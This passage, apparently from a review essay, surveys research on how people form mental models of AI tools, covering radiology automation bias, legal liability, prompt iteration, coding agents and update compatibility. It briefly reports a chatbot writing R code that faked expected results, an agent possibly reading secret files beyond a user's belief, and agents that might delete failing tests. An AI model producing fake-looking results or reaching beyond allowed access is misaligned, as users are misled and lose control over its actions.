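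When the AI's estimate was wrong, trainees still chose the right BI-RADS group 93 times. In 18 of those cases (19.4%), however, they recommended what the AI's estimate implied, such as routine screening for a patient who needed a biopsy. They chose the wrong group but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of readings.

This result is the most direct support from radiology for the fourth view. These trainees had classified the finding correctly, and trainees in general had little confidence in the wrong estimates (a median rating of 2 out of 5), yet some still acted on them. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees were handing over responsibility and using the AI's number for reassurance. This is a guess, because their study recorded decisions but not the reasons for them. A trainee may also have been unsure of their own correct category, in which case it was reasonable to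 give the AI some weight.

The problem mostly occurred among less experienced trainees. Those in their first three years recommended the right action in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for those in their fourth or fifth year. The junior trainees also classified fewer cases correctly when the estimate was wrong, so the AI misled them about the findings as well as what to do. Each group had only ten people, and they had no images to interpret, so the study is better evidence that the gap between judgement and action exists than of how common it is in hospitals.

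### The legal risk of disagreeing

Dratsch suggests in a Radiological Society of North America press release that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. Lawsuits make radiologists accountable, but may also give them a reason to follow the AI.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios on 23 November, covers this problem. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment behind the article in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The table shows how often jurors sided with the patient in that case.

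| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI found no bleeding either | 50% |
| The AI found no bleeding either, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 73% |

In the other case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had found the cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient's family.

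These verdicts give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI whatever it finds. A radiologist who misses a bleed is better off in court if the AI missed it too, and much worse off if she dismissed its warning. Rightly dismissing a false alarm brings her no legal benefit, because there is no injured patient to sue her and the decision never reaches a jury.

Even a radiologist with a perfect mental model of the software would feel pressure from the risk of a lawsuit. If that fear doubles the weight she gives to a miss, she orders a scan when the chance of a nodule is about 5% or higher, instead of 10%. In the scarring example, she might look up an earlier scan, conclude that the spot is 93% likely to be a scar, and order a new scan anyway.

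This fits the fourth view, in which people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing benefits against drawbacks, though the drawback here is a lawsuit rather than effort. Bernstein worries that radiologists will practise "defensive medicine", ordering extra tests mainly to protect themselves. But the experiment only measured how jurors react, so it doesn't show whether radiologists change their decisions in response.

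The first view applies to the jurors too. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right. Learning the AI's average error rate was enough to make some jurors more lenient towards the radiologist in their verdicts.

A hospital's routine also affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received a blood-thinning drug that caused irreversible brain damage. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the first group, 75% blamed the radiologist, compared with 53% in the second, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Recording an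 opinion before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect radiologists in court as well as from undue influence by the AI, but reading every scan twice takes up time the AI was supposed to save.

The legal pressure to agree with an AI extends beyond imaging and American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and an AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so physicians' opinions matter more there than a jury's would.

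Tacconelli and colleagues found that when an AI recommended the standard dose, people considered it less reasonable for a doctor to reject the advice than to accept it. But a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from standard care, which could explain the lower rating. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes this problem. Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had not. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Disagreeing with the AI therefore lowered the doctor's rating by about 0.4 points for either dose.

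Despite their training and experience, German physicians also gave lower ratings to a doctor who disagreed with the AI, though the difference was clear only for the nonstandard dose (6.07 versus 5.31).

People who read a short description and answer alone may decide differently from a jury that hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. Bettelheim notes that there are still few legal precedents. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance. These disclosures would help radiologists decide which flags to doubt only if they broke performance down by type of patient. A company could publish the 78% in the scarring example without giving that breakdown.

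## Does changing a prompt and trying again improve a developer's mental model?

A developer can run a small experiment on her chatbot by editing its prompt. She sees an answer, guesses its cause, changes the prompt and looks at the new answer. A radiologist can't change her software and run it again to see whether it still marks the same spot on a scan. A developer who runs thirty of these experiments in an afternoon ought to end up knowing the chatbot well.

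But she learns little from an experiment if the result would probably have been the same had her guess been wrong. Suppose she moves the fourteen-day rule to the top of the prompt, and the chatbot then gives the right return period. She concludes that the chatbot had been overlooking the rule. Its answers to the same question vary, though, so it might have given the right period without the edit.

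Suppose the chatbot got the return period wrong six times in ten before the edit. If the edit does nothing, the next answer still has a 40% chance of being right, and if the edit works, the chance is 95%. A developer who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should be 70% sure that the edit works after one right answer, and 99% sure after five in a row. Asking five times takes a minute. But if she also reworded the rule while moving it, she still can't tell whether the position or the wording made the difference.

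In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a more careful version of this cycle, treating the way data scientists build mental models of AI behaviour as a form of sensemaking. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises their account in four steps: collecting inputs and outputs, generating schemas (ways of organising the cases), generating hypotheses, and assessing those hypotheses. The developer might collect fifty conversations about returns, notice that most of the wrong answers concern sale items, guess that the chatbot is using an old sales policy, and test that guess on sale items she has not looked at yet.

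To try out their account, Cabrera and colleagues built AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The tool's workflow matched how they thought about the problem and helped them discover and confirm a range of model behaviours. However, the tool was designed around the four steps, so the study is weak evidence that people follow them unaided. A developer who has just read one customer's complaint may go straight from one output to a hypothesis, then test it on the same output.

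### One repaired answer and twelve broken ones

Suppose the developer has 200 test conversations, and her chatbot handles 170 of them correctly. She reads one of the 30 failures, in which the chatbot refused to take back a sale item. She adds a line to the prompt: "Always accept returns within fourteen days." The edit fixes 6 failures, including the one she read. But it breaks 12 other conversations, in which customers want to return engraved or made-to-order goods that the shop doesn't take back.

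| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 158 | 12 | 170 |
| Wrong before the edit | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

If she rechecks only the conversation she read, she will believe that the edit improved the chatbot, although its accuracy has fallen from 85% to 82%. She will probably also conclude that the chatbot needs firm rules, and add another "always" when she finds the next fault. She is now more confident in a less accurate mental model, and every later edit she bases on it may do more damage.

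A spot check can miss the new failures. If she rechecks ten random conversations from the 170 that used to go well, there is a 47% chance that she sees none of the 12 new failures. With thirty, the chance is still 9%. Rerunning all 200 would show her that the number that go well had fallen from 170 to 164, which is enough reason to undo the edit. To improve her mental model, she also has to read the new failures and notice that they all involve exceptions to the returns policy.

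Even a full rerun can mislead her if the chatbot's answers vary. In this example the edit caused all 18 changes, but in practice she would not know that. If an edit made no real difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about 24% of the time. To see how much the results vary by chance, she can run the old prompt twice and count how many conversations change.

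### What beginners conclude from one conversation

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people without expertise in AI try to improve a chatbot by writing prompts. The chatbot used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to talk people through a recipe. Participants mostly reacted to the last fault they had seen and did not test their prompts systematically. Their prompts did not work beyond the cases they had in mind.

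They also drew general conclusions from single conversations. When an instruction worked once, they tended to treat the problem as solved, and when it failed once, they tended to decide that the chatbot could not do what they wanted. Both conclusions are risky because the chatbot's answers vary.

Participants instructed the chatbot much as they would a person, expecting it to understand a plain request. They were reluctant to show it examples of good replies, although examples often worked better with models of that time. This part of the study is dated because current models follow plain instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so someone who writes to them as they would to a colleague will often get a good result.

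People tend to generalise from one case, and better models do not remove that tendency. They may even make it harder to correct. If a chatbot fails in only 2% of conversations, a developer who reads thirty at random has a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and she could easily conclude that the chatbot has no weaknesses. The study had only ten participants and used a single old model, so it can't show how common these habits are among people who write prompts for a living.

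### What experienced developers believe about their models

For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had built software around prompts. The developers had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had written a median of ten prompts that had to work for many different inputs. During the interview, 17 opened the prompt they were discussing.

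All 20 developers had learned about their model by running prompts and watching the results. They formed a belief about the model from an output, wrote a new rule or guideline based on that belief, and ran the prompt again. Yet 11 were not always confident in the mental models they had built. One had never been confident of predicting a model's behaviour and did not expect that to change.

Some of the developers' beliefs contradicted each other. Nine developers put examples in their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that mental models differ a lot between individuals. But the developers were using different AI models for different tasks, so both groups may have been right about their own software. The study did not test the developers' predictions, and its evidence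 that their mental models were unreliable comes from what they said about them.

The interviews show why many attempts may teach a developer little. Six developers described changing things more or less at random until a fault went away, which repairs the fault without revealing its cause. One wanted simpler explanations of computer code and told the model to write for a sixth grader. The explanations were too long, so he added that sixth graders don't like reading, and they became shorter "for some reason". Because he doesn't know why the addition worked, he can't say when it will stop working.

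Five developers asked the model to explain its own answers and felt that this helped them understand it. Liang and colleagues note that these explanations do not necessarily reflect how the model reached the answer. A developer who asks her chatbot why it promised thirty days may get a plausible but wrong explanation that blames an ambiguous rule, and then spend an hour rewriting that rule when it was already clear.

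Three developers also struggled to remember earlier versions of their prompts and what those versions had produced, and others confused versions that differed only slightly. Without a record, a developer has to compare the new output with her memory of the old one. Some developers tested more thoroughly. One tried a prompt by hand on three or four examples and later ran it on 50 to 100 cases, which made him more confident. Another used a second language model to score the results, but found that about one in ten failed tests was a scoring error.

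Eight developers had seen a prompt suddenly get worse, often because adding new requirements made the model stop following old ones. For one team, a minor model version change "broke almost everything". The team had spent weeks forming beliefs about a model it no longer used.

Iteration did teach these developers what they themselves wanted. One estimated that he had known only 20% of his requirements at the start and had discovered the rest by watching outputs. The developer with the online shop may never have considered whether customers could return engraved goods until a chatbot reply allowed it. Her prompt can improve a great deal this way without any change in her beliefs about the chatbot.

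Liang and colleagues expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, but they thought some uncertainty about the causes of errors would remain because natural language is ambiguous and small details of a prompt would still matter. Progress since 2024 has reduced the need for wording tricks, but a developer's beliefs about a model can still become outdated. In the 2026 study of legal rules, several results changed within six weeks even though the prompt stayed the same.

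Tools can make comparisons easier. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes tools that vary a prompt automatically or evaluate several prompts at once. The developer could use one to test the position of the returns rule separately from its wording.

A tool cannot help a developer who does not know enough to recognise a good answer. Viana and colleagues interviewed a graduate student who spent two hours prompting a chatbot to rearrange data in R, a programming language for statistics. The student did not understand the operation well enough to describe it, and made no progress. The student then solved the problem in half an hour using the documentation and video tutorials. Soon afterwards, the student noticed that a graph never changed, whatever data went into it. The chatbot had written a function that generated the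 results the student expected to see, and the student had accepted it as working code. Retrying the prompt could not have exposed the fault while the student judged each attempt by whether the graph looked right.

### Learning to steer, or just trying more often?

When a prompt fails, the developer has to decide whether to keep editing it or look for a better model. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems. A model's producibility is the quality and range of what it can produce, and its steerability is how well people can guide it to the output they want. The distance between a perfect result and the result a user gets is the sum of two gaps:

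(perfect result − best result the model can produce) + (best result the model can produce − result the user gets)

Suppose a perfect reply to a customer scores 10, the best reply the model can produce scores 9, and the reply from the developer's current prompt scores 6. Better prompting could raise her score to 9 but not to 10. She usually can't see that the model's limit is 9, so she doesn't know when to stop revising the prompt.

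In one study, people saw an image that a model had generated and tried to recreate it with the same model. The model could produce the image, so any failure had to come from how the person steered it. The 277 participants tried to recreate 554 images in total, using ten image models. They had five attempts at each image and saw the result of every attempt.

Other people then judged the attempts and found 60% of them unsatisfactory. The images tended to get closer to the goal, but not reliably. The fifth was closer than the first in 62% of comparisons, when chance alone would give 50%.

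The researchers also compared each person's first attempt with their best and found a 23% improvement on an automatic measure of similarity. This comparison is a poor test of learning, because even if people learned nothing and their five attempts varied at random, the best attempt would be a later one 80% of the time.

To find out how much of the gain came from simply trying again, the researchers had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or any results. This blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 rewrites. The 48% gap with equal attempts is probably an overestimate of what people learned about the image models, because people could see the goal and may have gained some of their advantage by adding a detail they had left out of the first prompt.

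There was a similar result in a smaller study, in which 62 people tried to get one of five language models to rewrite a news headline to match a target, without using the target's words. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the headlines, and the last attempt beat the first only about half the time. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the ban on using the target's words made the task harder than ordinary prompting, where the developer can write "fourteen days" in her prompt. The result is more relevant when she wants something she finds hard to describe, such as a reply that is friendly without being chatty.

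In another experiment, with 500 people and an older image model, some participants rewrote their prompts while others chose between variations that the system suggested. The last image was closer to the goal than the first in 74% of cases for those who chose, compared with 55% for those who rewrote. Choosing required much less of a mental model, because people could recognise a better image without having to predict which words would produce it.

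### When each attempt takes hours

Trial and error is practical when the chatbot answers in seconds. Twenty attempts at 20 seconds each take less than seven minutes. If the developer instead gives a coding agent a six-hour job, twenty attempts run back to back would take five days. She has to foresee most problems before she starts, and her mental model matters more because she has fewer chances to correct it.

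In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for the same long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. Participants gave the colleague the project's purpose and plenty of room to explore, but gave the AI detailed steps, criteria and limits.

One participant's brief for a colleague explained why a new product might matter and what decision the team had to make. The version for the AI included all of this and added a long list of instructions. The AI had to report daily on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. It also had to ask for help when uncertain, avoid assumptions and not be too wordy.

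The differences reflected what participants believed about each reader. They expected a colleague to infer what they left unsaid and to care about the result, whereas they expected the AI to take its instructions literally and to continue when it should have stopped to ask. They kept the colleague's brief short to respect his time, but gave the AI as much background as they could because they thought its capacity was almost unlimited.

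Unlike the beginners with the recipe chatbot, these professionals did not brief the AI as they would a person. Experience may explain the difference. One developer interviewed by Liang and colleagues said that the more prompts he designed, the more he realised a model needs more specific instructions than a person does. But the two studies involved different people, tasks and generations of AI, so comparing them can't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

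The study also does not show that the beliefs were right, because participants drew on their past experience and did not run either brief. A detailed brief can also preserve an outdated belief. If the developer always forbids her agent to delete failing tests, she never learns whether it would have deleted them. When a new version of the agent no longer needs the rule, she sees the same good behaviour as before and credits the rule.

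Petridis and colleagues suggest that agents should produce rough drafts, do a quick test run of the whole job, and check in when they meet an ambiguity or reach a milestone. Each of these would give the developer some evidence before a mistake has wasted much work. Some participants' solution was to run several agents on the same problem in parallel. A developer could then compare two briefs in six hours instead of twelve, provided she can afford the computing and has time to read both results.

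### What an agent can reach

Agents also raise questions that hardly mattered with chatbots that only produced text, such as which files an agent can open and what it can send elsewhere. Sanchez and colleagues argue that agents may make mental models harder to form because they are opaque, adapt over time and act on people's behalf across files, applications and the web. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) studied what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, which can take actions as well as answer.

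A programmer can iterate many times without correcting a false belief about a coding agent. Sanchez and colleagues use the illustration of a programmer who believes that the agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, though they give no figures for how many programmers believe this. Suppose she asks for a new feature, and the agent writes one that works. If the agent read a file of passwords along the way, the finished code might not show it. She could repeat the cycle a hundred times and improve her prompts considerably without ever seeing evidence against her belief.

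She would have to test the belief directly. She could put a made-up password in an ignored file and ask the agent what the password is. If the agent answers correctly, her belief is false. If it refuses or fails to find the file, she has learned less, because it might still open the file during another task. She would do better to keep anything as sensitive as a password where the agent has no access.

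### Approving less and interrupting more

Coding agents often ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, so records of use show how people's supervision changes with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed such records for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

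Experienced users seem to stop checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This may reflect a better mental model, in which they know roughly when the agent goes wrong. But part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Users who approve each action can prevent a mistake by refusing permission, while those who have switched approvals off can only interrupt. The experienced group also excludes people who gave up on the agent early, and the records can't be used to tell whether users stepped in at the right moments.

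### Feeling faster

Developers can be wrong about an AI tool's overall effect even after weeks of using it on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI tools.

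Even after finishing the tasks, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, only slightly less than they had predicted. They had seen every prompt, answer and correction, but not how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Waiting for an answer may also feel like less work than writing code, so a task can seem shorter than it was.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools, and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It decided to change the experiment's design.

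That reluctance is a problem for individual developers too. To find out how much time an agent saves her, a developer would have to do some comparable tasks without it and record how long they took.

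## Should people adjust to the system, or the system to people?

The software in the scarring example mistakes old scars for nodules. The hospital can teach its radiologists to look up earlier scans whenever a flagged patient has scarring, or the manufacturer can retrain the software to stop making the mistake. Either change would bring the radiologists' expectations closer to the software's behavior.

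Teaching people how a system behaves works best when a small group, such as a hospital's radiologists, uses it every day. Teaching can start at once and needs no access to the software, but every new radiologist has to be taught, and the next version of the system may make the lesson wrong. Changing the software helps everyone who uses it, including people who would never sit through a lesson, such as an online shop's customers. But retraining a model is expensive, and fitting it to people's expectations may make it less accurate.

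### Teaching people when to rely on a system

Someone has to discover that scarring matters before radiologists can be taught about it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used an algorithm to find what to teach. They assume that people start with a rough rule for when to let an AI answer, then treat each new case like the similar cases they remember. The algorithm searches past cases for the example, and the region of similar cases around it, that would most reduce the combined errors of person and AI. It repeats the search until it has enough examples for a lesson.

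The learner first answers each example alone, then sees the right answer, the AI's answer and whether to rely on the AI. The learner is then shown two contrasting examples and the words most typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes down a rule, such as "AI is good at soccer".

The researchers tested this with crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people studied nine examples and then answered 15 questions. For each question, they chose whether to let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Another 50 did not study the examples but could see the AI's answer before choosing. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the submitted answers matched the right ones.

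| | Lesson, AI's answer hidden | No lesson, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The lesson produced no overall gain, although it may have made up for people not seeing the AI's answers. It did little to help them choose which questions to leave to the AI. The AI was right on seven of each person's 15 questions, so it would have answered about 47% correctly if people had left questions to it at random.

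Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote accurate rules. Those 25 scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the others, but the 25 may just have been more careful readers. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. Following accurate rules would have produced a far higher score, so many people seem to have learned where the AI failed without acting on it.

### Lessons in plain language

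Half of the learners had failed to work out the rule, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write it for them. They recorded how people did a task with and without an AI. An algorithm then found regions of the data where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and the language model described each region. If it described a set of photographs as "highways at night", the algorithm looked for photographs outside the region that also fitted the description, such as a night-time street full of cars. The language model used these to write a more exact description, which mentioned that the highways were empty.

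In one experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants took lessons, some saw an on-screen recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and some had both. The traffic-light experiment had about 50 people in each condition.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
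|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by about five points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and people also decided faster. People given a simpler lesson, based on regions found by an older method, reached 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement. But the difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that the new algorithm chose better regions.

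Lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was already much better than the participants and its explanations often expressed uncertainty. Knowing when to ignore an AI is also little help to someone who can't answer the question either. The recommendations alone seemed to make people slower and less accurate, but the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.101).

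Both tasks took minutes, so people had little time to forget what they had learned. To find out what to teach, a hospital would also have to record its radiologists working with and without the software, and it might have to repeat this after an update.

### Showing how confident the system is

With a confidence score, people don't have to remember where a system fails. If the software marks a nodule and gives a 60% chance that the mark is right, the radiologist can take a closer look without knowing that the software has trouble with scars.

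How high the score should be before she accepts an answer depends on her own accuracy and the effort she would save. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a rule for this. Suppose a right decision gains one point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task herself costs λ points of effort. If she is right a share a of the time, she should accept when the system's confidence is at least

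a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose she is right 90% of the time, a mistake loses four points and doing the work herself loses half a point. The threshold is then 0.9 − 0.5/5, or 80%. She should accept an answer with 85% confidence even though she would be more accurate herself, because the small gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort.

The rule assumes that the confidence scores are accurate and that people use them rationally. The radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities gave them about a quarter of the correct weight. Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an AI's confidence.

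It may help to show people an estimate of their own reliability as well as the AI's. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study in which people predicted whether someone's income was above a certain level, and did better when they saw estimated confidence for both themselves and the AI. This makes sense, because the rule depends on the person's accuracy as much as the AI's.

Another proposal is to adjust the displayed confidence so that people rely on the AI the right amount. For radiologists who give the software too little weight, a display might show 85% when the actual confidence is 70%. Mozannar and colleagues object that this deliberately misleads people about the AI's ability. It could also backfire once users noticed that answers marked 85% were right only 70% of the time.

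### Updates that break what people have learned

An update can make a system more accurate and its users' mental models less so. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose measuring how far an update preserves the answers people have learned to trust. Its compatibility is

(cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

By this measure, the developer's "always accept returns" edit scored 158/170, or 93%.

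Suppose Marvin, the assembly-line AI, is right about 80 of 100 objects and wrong about all 20 small circles. A player who knows this accepts its advice on everything except small circles. An update then raises its accuracy to 85%. In one version of the update, Marvin is still wrong about 15 of the small circles but right about everything else. In the other, it is right about every small circle but wrong about 15 large blue squares that it used to get right. As before, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16.

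| | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings if the player keeps her old rule | Earnings once she learns the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 80% | | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| Compatible update | 85% | 100% | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| Incompatible update | 85% | 81% | 20 cents | 340 cents |

After the incompatible update, a player who keeps her old rule accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and her earnings fall by 300 cents. If she takes 100 objects to notice the change, she needs another 1,500 objects to earn back the loss.

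Bansal and colleagues tested this by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 objects. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the work, reports that compatible updates improved players' results. After an incompatible update, players did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its new errors. The game ended 75 objects after the update, so it measured how much relearning hurt players' results but gave them little time to benefit from the higher accuracy. Someone who uses a system for years might still prefer the incompatible update, especially if the developers announce what has changed.

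The researchers also found that ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. They trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Most real updates probably involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in data, so these figures may overstate the usual problem.

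Their remedy is a penalty for new errors. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as a program's predictions get worse. The researchers count the loss again for cases the old version got right:

total loss = usual loss + w × (loss on cases the old version got right)

If w is 2, a mistake on one of these cases counts three times as much as the same mistake elsewhere. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes fitting the update to each user to improve this trade-off, but the gains in that study varied widely between users.

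### New errors in language models

Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but every update introduced new errors. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved.

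Confidence scores can warn users about some of these new errors. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the new version was less confident in a newly wrong answer than in a still-correct one in 82% to 85% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. On harder mathematics, the figure was only 57% to 68%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version. This repaired some errors but lost some of the new version's improvements, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain.

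In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained an extra component for the updated model, which reduced the new errors introduced by the update by up to 40%. During training, this component learns from the new version where it already predicts the next piece of text correctly, and from the old version elsewhere. They argue that when the updated model can't give a better answer, it should repeat the old version's mistakes, since users may have learned to cope with them. If the developer's colleagues recognise the chatbot's usual wrong answer about customs duty, they might not notice a different wrong answer.

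Bansal and colleagues saw copying old mistakes as a drawback of one of the penalties they tried. The two positions are compatible if the model repeats only mistakes it would otherwise replace with new ones. But a developer can't always tell during training which mistakes the model could have learned to avoid.

### Is the most accurate system the best teammate?

Developers can also train a system from the start to suit the person who will check its answers. Bansal and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that accuracy matters most on the answers people will accept. If a radiologist always reads the uncertain cases herself, the software's accuracy on those cases hardly matters.

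Suppose a right decision gains one point and a wrong one loses one, and that the radiologist is always right but her own work costs half a point. By the rule above, she should accept answers with at least 75% confidence. Two systems each read 100 scans:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, all right | 50 | 70 |
| Uncertain answers | 50, of which 37 right | 30, of which 15 right |
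| Right answers without the radiologist | 87 | 85 |
| Points with the radiologist | 50 + 25 = 75 | 70 + 15 = 85 |

The first system is more accurate, but its uncertain answers are right only 74% of the time, so she does all 50 of those scans herself. The second saves her 20 scans.

Systems with this advantage proved hard to train. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to maximise the points that a person and system could expect, given the system's confidence. Expected points rose in most tests, but the points that a person following the rule would actually have earned often fell, including on all four real datasets with both kinds of program tested. On one set of credit data, a program learned to be uncertain about everything, and its accuracy dropped from 73% to 48%. The researchers had assumed that the person was always right, so leaving every case to her seemed better than giving advice.

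No people took part in these tests, and real users would not follow the rule perfectly. The argument that the most accurate system may not be the best teammate is sound, but the experiments don't show that developers can use it to improve decisions.

### Failing where people expect failure

On the third view, people expect an AI to fail on tasks that humans find hard. A developer could therefore train a model so that it fails on those tasks rather than on easy ones. This could matter because Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model may do worse on the tasks people choose to give it.

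Changing a model to match people's expectations could waste its abilities. If a model solves hard equations but makes mistakes in simple sums, its developers can match those expectations by fixing the mistakes or by making the model refuse the equations. Fixing the mistakes improves the model, and the only drawback is that the work might have gone into other improvements. If the model refuses the equations instead, people lose something useful, and those who would have checked the answers anyway gain nothing.

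Another way is to train the model to recognise when it is likely to fail. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small language models most for a right answer, less for saying "I don't know" and least for a wrong answer. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model declined most problems but was right on about two-thirds of those it answered, compared with about a fifth for the less cautious model, assuming that model attempted every problem as instructed.

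This is good evidence against the idea that making a model's failures more predictable must make it much less capable, although the result depends on the training method. With a standard method, some models learned to decline every task. Arora and colleagues designed their method to preserve an incentive to attempt the task. In the game Minesweeper, it increased successes and reduced errors.

If a model flags questions it can't answer, users don't need to predict where it will fail, so its failures don't have to match their expectations. But it will still give some wrong answers, and users may check its answers less carefully once they are used to seeing "I don't know".

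Fitting systems to people also requires knowing what people want, which is difficult for language models. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), users expressed an average of 2.91 expectations for a response. Even with many more guesses than that, the strongest of six models anticipated only about 40% of users' expectations. The models were better at anticipating how people wanted an answer organised than what would make it practical. The developer will therefore often do better to ask her customers what they expect than to ask a model.

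### Consistent character and published intentions

People predict one another's behaviour partly from character. Someone who knows that a colleague admits mistakes expects her to admit the next one, even in an unfamiliar task. If a language model is equally candid in translation, coding and customer service, users can apply what they learn about its candour in one task to the others.

This would make use of people's tendency to project human traits onto AI, but only for predicting conduct. A model with a steady, thoughtful manner may still be good at translation and bad at customs law. Players in the trivia game judged an agent's competence by its tone without seeing any of its answers, so a consistent character could easily make people expect consistent ability. A less human-like presentation reduced that kind of mistake in the delegation experiment with Morgan, but it might also make a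 model's character harder to recognise.

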